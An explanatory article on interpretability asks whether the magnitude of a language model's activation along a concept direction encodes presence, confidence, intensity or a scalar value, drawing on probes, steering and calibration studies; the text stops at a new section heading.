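# What the magnitude along an activation direction encodes: presence, confidence, intensity or a scalar value

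## Activations, directions and projections

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. The network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and researchers often treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as anger or the French language corresponds to a direction in that space, and a point far out in the anger direction comes from a text that has something to do with anger. Researchers measure how far out a point lies to monitor a model for a concept, and they change that distance to alter the model's behavior.

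People who use the magnitude along an activation direction often leave implicit what it measures. For an anger direction, a large value might mean that anger is present, that the signs of anger are clear, or that the anger is intense. For a year or latitude direction, the value might represent the quantity itself.

### From text to vectors

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the input into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of "cat" becoming token 1777. The number has no meaning in itself, but the model uses it to look up a row in a table learned in training. That row is the token's first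 vector, its embedding.

The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how the vector for "bank" comes to differ between a sentence about mortgages and one about fishing. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's update in essentially this form, leaving out the normalization layers that rescale the vector before each part uses it:

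$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.

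An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that the network holds for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers produces 4,000 activations for a text of 100 tokens. Each activation has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. So a claim that a text "activates" a concept is incomplete without the token and the layer. Many researchers use the activation at the last token of the prompt, and others average the activations over a passage.

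Elhage and colleagues explain why there is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to have their own meanings, with coordinate 512 standing for anger, for example. Layers take information out of the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and put information back by addition. Setting normalization aside, one could therefore rotate the whole space, and every matrix to match, without changing the model's output. Coordinate 512 would then be a mixture of all the old coordinates. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, which are all the geometric picture needs.

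### How far an activation reaches

The length of a vector, its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A direction is a vector whose norm is exactly 1, so that it points somewhere without contributing any size of its own. To find out how far an activation $x$ reaches along a direction $d$, one multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result is the dot product $x \cdot d$, and when $d$ has norm 1 it is also the projection of $x$ onto $d$. Whatever the projection misses lies at right angles to $d$, so every activation splits into two parts:

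$$x = (x \cdot d)\,d + x_{\perp}$$

A three-dimensional example shows what this split keeps and what it discards. Let $d = (\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which is a unit vector because its squared coordinates, 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, add up to 1. The activations $p = (2, 2, 1)$ and $q = (8, -4, 1)$ have the same dot product with $d$, since 4/3 + 4/3 + 1/3 = 3 for $p$ and 16/3 − 8/3 + 1/3 = 3 for $q$.

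| | $p = (2, 2, 1)$ | $q = (8, -4, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto $d$ | 3 | 3 |
| Part along $d$ | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Part orthogonal to $d$ | (0, 0, 0) | (6, −6, 0) |
| Norm | 3 | 9 |
| Cosine of the angle to $d$ | 1 | 1/3 |

The two activations have the same projection even though $q$ is three times as long, because $p$ points entirely along $d$ and most of $q$ points elsewhere. The last row of the table connects the others, since the projection equals the norm times the cosine. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates its projections this way, from a stored cosine and norm for each token. A projection can therefore stay the same while an activation turns towards the direction, if the activation's norm shrinks to compensate.

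Whether $p$ and $q$ deserve the same score depends on the role of the part orthogonal to $d$. That part may hold everything else about the token, such as its grammar and topic, in which case $p$ and $q$ contain the same amount of the concept. But if later layers respond to the share of the vector that points along $d$, then $p$ contains three times as much. The second possibility is plausible because of the normalization layers, since shrinking $q$ to the length of $p$ reduces its projection from 3 to 1. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) therefore describes each activation by its norm and its cosine separately.

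### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect texts that have a property and texts that lack it, average each group's activations, and subtract one average from the other. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses this method for pairs such as valid and invalid, but sorts the examples by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who feel each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across emotions.

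A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. It learns a weight for each coordinate of the activation $x$ and an offset $b$, and its score is $w \cdot x + b$. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary between "yes" and "no". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) takes the vector perpendicular to this boundary as the direction of the concept. The score is then the projection onto this direction, multiplied by the length of $w$, plus $b$. If the labels are numbers, such as years or populations, the same formula gives a regression that predicts them.

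A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set usually holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has coordinates, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive on any one token. Each active direction gets a positive coefficient, called its feature strength. The coefficient resembles a projection but is not one, because the autoencoder computes it with a separate set of weights, adds an offset, and sets any negative result to zero.

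How a direction is found affects what distance along it could mean. Regression on years has a built-in scale because the labels are years, whereas a difference of means between angry and calm texts has none because the labels record only which texts are angry, not how angry they are. If the projection onto that second direction rises with the degree of anger, that is a finding about the network and shouldn't be assumed in advance.

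Researchers use a direction $d$ in two ways. Reading means projecting new activations onto it and recording the result. Steering means adding a multiple $\alpha d$ to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), $\alpha$ sets both the strength and the sign of the steering, and a run with $\alpha = 0$ is the control. Steering can test whether a direction affects the output, which reading alone cannot do. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows only that activations and labels correlate, and the network might not use the information.

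The effect of $\alpha$ depends on the norm of the activations, since adding a vector of length 10 is an enormous change at a layer where activations have norm 5 and a negligible one where they have norm 1,000. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state steering strength relative to the average norm at the layer, so that 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as a typical activation. Even then, the same vector affects different tokens differently. Adding $3d$ to both activations in the example above raises both projections from 3 to 6. The norm of $p$ doubles from 3 to 6 and its angle to $d$ doesn't change, while the norm of $q$ grows only from 9 to about 10.4 and its cosine with $d$ rises from 0.33 to 0.58. Aparin and Gaintseva's main criticism of additive steering is that it changes norm and angle together, in proportions that depend on the original activation.

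### Four readings of one number

Suppose a restaurant chain builds a probe for the concept "hot" and runs it over customers' reviews of its soup. One review gets a projection of 4 and another gets 8. Even if the probe works, the difference could mean at least four things.

Suppose two soup reviews have projections of 4 and 8 on a direction for heat. If the magnitude encodes presence, both reviews are about hot soup, and the gap comes from incidental differences in wording or in whatever else the activation holds. If it encodes confidence, the second review is more likely to describe hot soup. If it encodes intensity, the soup in the second review is hotter. If it encodes a scalar value, the projection represents the temperature itself, so after a suitable conversion 4 might correspond to 40°C and 8 to 80°C. Intensity and scalar value can look alike, but they differ at the low end of the scale.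 A projection near zero means little or no heat if it measures intensity, whereas a low projection that measures temperature represents a low temperature, such as that of a chilled gazpacho.

Whether a projection encodes presence, confidence or intensity matters when someone acts on the scores. Suppose a restaurant manager scores reviews by their projection onto a direction for heat. One customer writes that the soup was hot, properly hot, just as soup should be, and another writes that she still cannot taste anything after the first spoonful. If the projection tracks confidence, the first review would score higher because it mentions heat twice, while the second only implies it. A manager who took the scores for intensity and started with the highest would reach the burned customer after the satisfied one. If the projection tracks intensity and the manager takes it for confidence, he would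 discard low-scoring reviews as doubtful cases even when they clearly describe lukewarm soup. If the projection encodes only presence, the differences between scores above the cut-off are noise and can't be used to rank those reviews.

Reading the score as confidence does not make it a probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to classify statements. It treats their raw scores as having no probabilistic interpretation and fits a second model on held-out data to convert them into probabilities.

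The same ambiguity applies to steering. A stronger intervention along the "hot" direction might make a model describe hotter soup, or it might only make the model mention heat more reliably, without describing a higher temperature.

The readings are hard to tell apart in ordinary text because they mostly agree. A review of scalding soup is usually also an unmistakable review of hot soup, so a probe that tracked only confidence would still correlate fairly well with temperature. Separating the readings takes cases where confidence and intensity differ, like the two customers above, where the heat is explicit but mild in one review and extreme but implied in the other.

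Some authors have proposed rules for what the magnitude should encode. Braun treats the projection as a continuous measure of how strong a feature is, with size and sentiment as examples, but allows that the magnitude may mean something else for categories without an order, such as languages or animals. One of the notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) goes further and includes intensity in the definition of a linear representation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, expect magnitude to follow the degree of properties that come in degrees, such as weight, loudness or redness. For particular things, and for properties that something either has or lacks, they take it to show how much evidence the input gives for the concept, or how salient the input makes it.

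Salience is not quite the same as evidence, and it fits none of the four readings neatly. A travel article, for example, can mention the Golden Gate Bridge unmistakably but only in passing. The rule also has a weakness with graded properties. Soup can be more or less hot, but a network trained to predict text could represent how hot the soup is, or only how likely it is that the text is about hot soup. The grammar of the word "hot" does not determine which one it represents.

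## What definitions of a linear feature say about magnitude

Most formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis go back to a formula in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found five papers that used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and they trace the increase to this formulation. It describes an activation $h$ as a weighted sum of directions:

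$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

A feature here is any property of the input that a network might track, such as anger or the French language. $W_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, and $x_i$ is that feature's activation value. An angry review in French would contribute some amount of the anger vector and some amount of the French vector.

The formula doesn't restrict what $x_i$ stands for. It could be 1 or 0 for presence, a probability for confidence, a degree for intensity, or a year. For their experiments, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial features that are zero most of the time and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say an exponential one would have been just as natural. An absent feature has the value 0, but the experiments would be the same whether 0.3 meant "slightly" or "possibly".

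The formula also does not fix a unit for $x_i$, because doubling $W_i$ and halving $x_i$ gives the same activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that comparing lengths requires a fixed scale, which the hypothesis does not supply. Their example is a study of refusal in chat models that reported two successful interventions with one vector as evidence for a single refusal direction. Its length affected the result when the researchers added the vector to activations, but not when they removed its direction from activations, because they normalized it first.

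### Composition as addition, intensity as scaling

Chris Olah, one of the authors of the original formula, returned to it in a July 2024 note for Anthropic. He thought the definition had run together two claims: that each feature occupies a single direction, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The occasion was the discovery that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Olah kept the mathematical claim and dropped the requirement of a single direction. A representation is linear, on his revised definition, if it has two properties:

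- **Composition as addition.** The representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations.
- **Intensity as scaling.** Representing a feature more intensely means lengthening its vector.

He considered a third property, that a linear function can read off a feature's intensity up to some noise. He wasn't sure how to formalize it or whether it belonged in the definition.

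Scaling puts a constraint on the circle of weekdays. Each point on the circle defines a ray that starts at zero and passes through the point. Moving outwards along the Tuesday ray gives more Tuesday, and to get Wednesday one has to turn. So changes of meaning have to be changes of angle, and the whole circle shrinks to a single point as the intensity goes to zero. (Olah allows a constant offset to shift that point away from the origin.)

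### Why a birth year on a line is not an intensity

Suppose a network stores people's birth years along one direction, with 0 for 1900 and 1 for 2000, so that someone born in 1960 gets 0.6. Scaling this value changes which year it represents. Doubling it gives 1.2, which is 2020, and halving it gives 0.3, which is 1930. This doesn't fit an account of intensity as scaling, in which doubling the value should give a stronger version of the same thing.

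One coordinate can carry an intensity or a value such as a birth year, but not both. Moving the zero doesn't help, because whichever year is at 0 gets the same value as a text that mentions no birth year. Multiplying strength by year doesn't help either, because 0.3 could then mean 1930 at full strength or 1960 at half strength.

The argument is weaker for quantities such as loudness, where zero means none of the quantity and doubling the value means twice as much of it. Even for loudness, a text about total silence and one unrelated to sound would both get zero.

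One could defend the single line by saying that it represents lateness instead of the year. Moving along it then gives more of the same feature, because 1980 is later than 1960. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. Lee and colleagues describe experimental support for this in a network trained on Othello games. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%.

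Lateness would satisfy Braun's definition of scalability, the third of five increasingly strong properties that a linear direction might have. Scalability requires only that the strength of the feature rise steadily with the magnitude along the direction, and the order of the years is enough for that. Olah's definition of scaling requires more, and lateness doesn't meet it because "twice as late" means nothing when the zero is an arbitrary year. Renaming the feature also doesn't help with a text that gives no birth year, which still looks like a text about someone born in 1900.

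Braun doesn't expect scalability to hold everywhere. It may fail for unordered categories such as languages, and the magnitude may saturate, so that moving further along the direction changes little. Braun also cites experiments on small recurrent networks with "onion-like" representations, in which a short vector and a long vector along the same axis stand for different classes. In those networks the magnitude encodes which class is present, much as it does for birth year.

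Beckmann and Queloz warn against always reading the magnitude as the amount of a property. However, their rule for what else it can mean does not cover a birth year encoded along a line, because a magnitude of 0.8 indicates neither a higher degree of a birth year nor a stronger representation of one than 0.6 does.

Networks do learn such lines, at least when the task calls for them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous American cities to predict in which of eight compass directions one city lies from another. A linear probe then predicted the coordinates of held-out cities from the network's embeddings with an average $R^2$ of 0.98. The network also relied on those coordinates. Keeping only the directions that carry them and removing the rest of the embedding reduced accuracy from 97.9% to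 93.2%, while removing only those directions instead reduced it to 22.4%.

Prieto and colleagues call a feature value-coding if a linear function can recover a real number from the activation, and presence-coding if a linear classifier can recover a yes or no. They think value-coding features may conflict with mathematical linearity, or be an exception to it. Their example is a direction that holds the cosine of an angle. Scaling up that value gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number greater than 1, which can't be a cosine.

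The wider literature can obscure this distinction. Lee and colleagues list the Golden Gate Bridge, the latitude of places and the release dates of books as features with linear representations. That is fair if "linear" means that a linear probe can read the feature or that adding a vector can steer it, but a larger projection need not mean the same thing in all three cases.

### Two ways to keep presence and value

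One remedy is to use separate directions for presence and value. Prieto and colleagues speculate that language models do something like this, and that a city's representation contains a component for its coordinates. For birth years, the first direction would encode how strongly a birth year is present and the second would encode the year.

The other remedy uses length for presence and angle for value. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the activation for an input $x$ as

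$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x), \qquad \lVert v_f(x) \rVert = 1,$$

where the sum runs over the features present in $x$. The factor $\rho_f(x)$ is a positive number for the presence of feature $f$, and the unit vector $v_f(x)$ can point in different directions for different values of the feature. If $v_f$ never changes, this is the formula from *Toy Models of Superposition* with non-negative values.

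For the birth years, let $z$ be the position in the century, so that 1960 is 0.6 and 1980 is 0.8. Modell and colleagues show that an arc is enough to store such a number, and the simplest arc represents $z$ as the unit vector $(\sqrt{1-z^2},\ z)$.

| Text | Separate directions | Length and angle |
|---|---|---|
| No birth year | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Born 1900, presence 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Born 1960, presence 1 | (1, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
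| Born 1960, presence 2 | (2, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Born 1980, presence 1 | (1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Unlike the single line, both codes distinguish a birth year of 1900 from no birth year. They differ in how one decodes the year.

If presence and year have separate directions, a linear probe can read the year from the second coordinate, whatever the value of the first. But scaling the whole contribution changes the year. For example, doubling (1, 0.6) gives (2, 1.2), which reads as 2020. Making the birth year more prominent without altering it would require increasing only the first coordinate.

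If length encodes presence and angle encodes the year, doubling the whole contribution doesn't change the year, because (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, 1.2) point in the same direction. A probe fitted to texts with presence 1 would use the second coordinate as the year, so it would wrongly give 2020 for the person with presence 2. The correct reading is 1.2 divided by the vector's length of 2, and dividing by the length is not a linear operation.

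This also applies to shapes other than the arc. If doubling the presence doubles the vector, it also doubles every dot product with the vector, so no linear probe can return the same year at both presences. Olah's third property avoids the problem because it requires the intensity, not the value, to be linearly readable. Under these definitions, a high $R^2$ for a year probe therefore means that either the network stores the year separately from its presence or the presence hardly varied in the texts the researchers used.

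Modell and colleagues do not say whether $\rho$ measures confidence, prominence or degree. Their example shows that what $\rho$ encodes depends on which properties one includes in the feature's value. For the feature "color", the value includes hue, saturation and lightness, so the angle encodes the saturation of a red, which many people would call its intensity, and the length indicates only that color is present.

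### Distance along the curve

If the angle encodes the value, the next question is whether angles can be converted into differences in value. Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as years and the number of years separating them. They assume that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine between two vectors falls as the squared distance between the values grows.

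Their main result follows from the geometry of unit vectors. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. If the cosine between the vectors for two values a small distance $d$ apart is about $1 - c\,d^2$, the vectors are about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$ apart. Adding up many such steps shows that path length along the curve is proportional to the distance between the values. The cosine between two distant points doesn't reliably give the distance between their values, because the curve may bend between them.

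They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, after using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation that concerns years. The years fell in nearly perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but were not evenly spaced. The fit became good (a correlation of 0.99) when the researchers measured the distance between years on the logarithm of 2019 minus the year. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They adopted the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

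A linear probe can nonetheless find evenly spaced years. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) searched for the function of a date that a linear probe predicts best from a language model's activations, and at every layer that function was very close to the year itself. Steps can be uneven along a curve and still be even along a direction. On the arc in the table, the second coordinate is exactly $z$, but going from 0 to 0.2 turns the vector by about 11.5 degrees and going from 0.6 to 0.8 turns it by about 16.3. So a statement about how far apart two years are in a model needs to specify whether the distance is along the curve or along the direction.

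The experiment on years can't show what $\rho$ means, because the researchers rescaled every vector to length 1 before measuring. It supports the part of the definition about the angle but doesn't test the part about length.

### When a stored value can be recovered

Writing an activation as a sum of values times directions doesn't guarantee that the values can be recovered from it, even by the network's next layer. Activations have fewer dimensions than there are features to store, so the directions overlap, and a reading along one feature's direction includes contributions from other features. Researchers call this overlapping storage superposition and the unwanted contributions interference.

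Detecting whether a feature is present can tolerate more interference than reading its value. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a feature weakly linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it. This is enough to detect presence, but it doesn't constrain magnitude, so two inputs with the feature may lie 2 and 200 units from the boundary. The paper's stricter definition requires a linear function that returns the feature's value on every input with an error below a small $\varepsilon$. For a yes-or-no feature, the function must then return a value close to 1 for every input that has the feature, and any differences among these values are error.

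*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) imposes the same kind of condition on all features at once. It defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, as in the formula from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation is within $\varepsilon$ of the feature's value. If values from −1 to 1 represent the years 1900 to 2000, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 means that the probe can be off by up to five years.

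Accessibility requires more dimensions. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If the decoding must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice, up to a constant, and that the number can't be much smaller. Doubling the number of features active at once then roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. The lower limit also holds for yes-or-no features that a linear classifier only has to sort correctly, so encoding only presence wouldn't save many dimensions in the worst case.

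A value is linearly accessible only if its probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the vectors that represent the other features. The probe vector need not point in the same direction as the vector that represents its own feature. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". To add numbers to their example, let the vector for cat be (1, 0) and the vector for happy be (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A text with a cat value of 1 and a happy value of 0.5 then has the activation (1.3, 0.4).

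Projecting this activation onto the happy vector gives 1.1, more than twice the true value of 0.5, because the cat vector points partly in the same direction. The dot product with the probe vector (0, 1.25), which is orthogonal to the cat vector, is exactly 0.5. For cat, the dot product with the probe vector (1, −0.75) is exactly 1, whereas projecting onto the cat vector gives 1.3. So the direction one would add to make a text happier is the wrong one for measuring how happy it is. Anyone who finds a direction by steering and then treats projections onto it as amounts risks this error.

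A trained network can make use of interference, which Garg and colleagues treat as error. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia. Each true value is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at only 0.2. Words that tend to accompany it, such as "December", pushed the value up towards 1, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". Although the feature was defined as presence alone, its reconstructed value rose with the supporting evidence in the rest of the passage, as a measure of confidence would.

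## Presence and confidence in a probe's score

Researchers usually train a probe on yes-or-no labels, which record only whether a concept is present. The probe's score can still take any value, and that value behaves like confidence for basic statistical reasons.

### From projection to probability

Suppose half the texts in a set contain a concept. Projections onto the concept's direction follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 for the texts without the concept and mean 3 for the texts with it, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

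For a new text with projection $x$, the odds that the concept is present are the height of the "present" curve at $x$ divided by the height of the "absent" curve. The logarithm of these odds is

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = \frac{(x-1)^2 - (x-3)^2}{2} = 2(x-2).$$

The $x^2$ terms cancel because the spreads are equal, which leaves a straight line. The formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{log-odds}})$ converts the result to a probability.

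| Projection | Log-odds | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% |

With class means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, a common spread $\sigma$ and a share $\pi$ of texts that contain the concept, the formula becomes

$$\text{log-odds}(x) = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right) + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This is a multiple of the projection plus an offset, the same form as a linear probe's score. Logistic regression, a common way to train such a probe, fits the multiple and the offset so that the score estimates the log-odds.

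Both numbers depend on the training data. If only one text in ten contained the concept, the last term would be about −2.2, and a projection of 3 would give a probability of 45% instead of 88%. The straight line also depends on equal spreads. If the texts with the concept had a spread of 0.5, a projection of 3 would give 94% and a projection of 5 only 67%, because the wider "absent" curve falls off more slowly at high projections. A linear probe would still give the text at 5 the higher score.

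### An intense example and an unusual one

Only about 2% of the texts with the concept reach a projection of 5, but texts without it do so even more rarely, so the formula gives a 99.8% probability that the concept is present. That probability doesn't depend on why a particular text scored so high. A review might reach 5 because the soup was scalding, or because the reviewer described lukewarm soup in odd words that happened to add 2 to the projection.

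Yes-or-no data is not enough to distinguish these cases, however much of it there is. In one network, a hot-soup review might have a projection of 3 plus an amount that depends on how much hotter than average the soup was. In another, it might have a projection of 3 plus variation from incidental wording, with the same spread. Both networks produce the same projections with the same labels, so training gives the same probe. Comparing its scores with how often the concept is present would also confirm the 99.8% in both. A probe's score can therefore measure confidence perfectly and also rise with intensity.

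Separating intensity from confidence requires texts that vary one while holding the other fixed. In one set, every review would make clear that the soup was hot, but the temperature would vary, say 60, 70 and 80°C. In the other set, the soup would always be at 70°C, but the evidence would vary from a thermometer reading to a remark about steam. The share of readers who agree that the soup was hot would measure certainty. A projection that rises only with temperature tracks intensity, and one that rises only with certainty tracks confidence. If it is flat in both sets, only presence is left.

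The formula also assumes that every text belongs to one of the two groups. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 language models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which a model has no basis for calling true or false. Probes built from the difference between the average activations of true and false statements often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even with an added procedure that could return "neither". When an activation comes from neither group, its distance from the boundary isn't evidence for either.

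Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain about the statement or the probe's direction may fail to separate statements of that kind. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, although a network could represent an estimate and its uncertainty separately, as in the representations of a belief's mean and spread discussed in a later section.

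### Comparing scores with frequencies

Correctness is a good property for testing the confidence reading, because a factual answer is usually either right or wrong, with no degrees of intensity that could be mistaken for confidence. A probe for correctness is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. An ECE of 0.05 means that this weighted average gap is 5 percentage points.

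A separate measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every log-odds would leave it unchanged but could make the calibration much worse.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a logistic probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probe reads the activation just before a model gives its answer, after the model has reasoned in text. They compared its scores with the confidence that the model itself stated, first on new TriviaQA questions and then on three question sets that the probe had never seen. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

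| Question set | Answers correct | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.075 | 0.661 |

The second row fits a projection that follows the model's chance of being right, but not one that marks each answer as correct or incorrect with some noise added. If correct answers had one fixed distribution of projections and incorrect answers another, moving from 73% correct to 27% correct would lower the true log-odds by about 2 at every projection, and answers scored at 88% would be right only half the time. The probe's scores stayed accurate, so the projections must have moved down on the harder questions.

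The probe's score mostly reflects how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, and much less whether a particular answer is correct. When Xi and colleagues compared only sampled answers to the same question, the score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for a second model. The AUROC was higher on every question set when they pooled answers to different questions. Choosing the answer with the highest score did about as well as taking a majority vote.

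Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used graded labels for certainty, which is half of the design described above. They had models answer each question 50 times and trained a linear regression to predict the share of correct answers from an activation. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, projections onto the regression's direction had a correlation of 0.80 with that share. The average projections for correct and incorrect answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, close to the 2 in the worked example.

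The model's stated confidence was also linearly readable, but from a direction nearly orthogonal to the one that tracks how often the model is right (cosine below 0.04). Two directions that a researcher might both label "confidence" can therefore measure different things.

### Where calibration fails

Other results show much worse calibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic probes to recognize correct answers to medical exam questions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each probe on four styles of writing, from textbook prose to casual chat. On the textbook style, the average AUROC was 0.775, so the probes ranked answers fairly well. But the average ECE over the 16 combinations of model and style was 0.341, and no combination had an ECE below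 0.19.

The probes had about 800 training examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in an activation. Logistic regression can then separate the training examples almost perfectly by making the weights very large, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. This may explain part of the gap with Xi and colleagues, who trained their probe on 10,000 questions.

Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to probabilities on held-out data, cut the average ECE to 0.135. That may be close to the lowest ECE we could expect from this test, because with about 100 test examples in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 if its scores were evenly spread.

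Mishra and colleagues also compared the probe with the model's output probability, which they measured by asking whether an answer was correct and taking the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The two ranked answers about equally well in the two larger models, and the probe was better by 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC in the smaller ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise found that neither probes nor output-based confidence measures were better overall. After Platt scaling, a linear probe had the lowest average squared error, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best output measure, but the output measures generally had a lower ECE.

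A probe's calibration also depends on its type. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a model that forecasts news events. Their chosen probe ranked forecasts about as well as the model's stated confidence (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758) but was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). That probe reads how activations vary together across a text, so its score isn't a projection onto one direction. Another type, which takes a weighted average of activations over the text, ranked forecasts about as well, but its scores were consistently too high. In GLM-4.7-Flash, a linear probe on the unweighted average had an ECE of 0.054, against 0.287 for stated confidence.

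A probe's scores can also be too cautious. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes on models that grade other models' answers. The probes were generally better calibrated than the alternatives, but they were underconfident on RewardBench, one of the test sets, and for several models the model's stated confidence was better calibrated there.

When a probe is applied to a new kind of text, the order of its scores is often more reliable than their scale. The TriviaQA probe still ranked answers to mathematics problems, but its scores no longer matched how often the answers were correct. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on simple factual statements and tested them on other tasks. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved classification but worsened calibration on some tasks, which they attribute to overconfident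 scores.

The offset $b$ can shift when the input format changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to the same kind of statements in a chat format. The direction still separated true from false, but the offset had changed, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. It also warns that the direction might track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. The direction itself can also fail to transfer between tasks. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained on one task largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers on another, although new probes trained on each task could still tell them apart.

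### A score raised by a correlated concept

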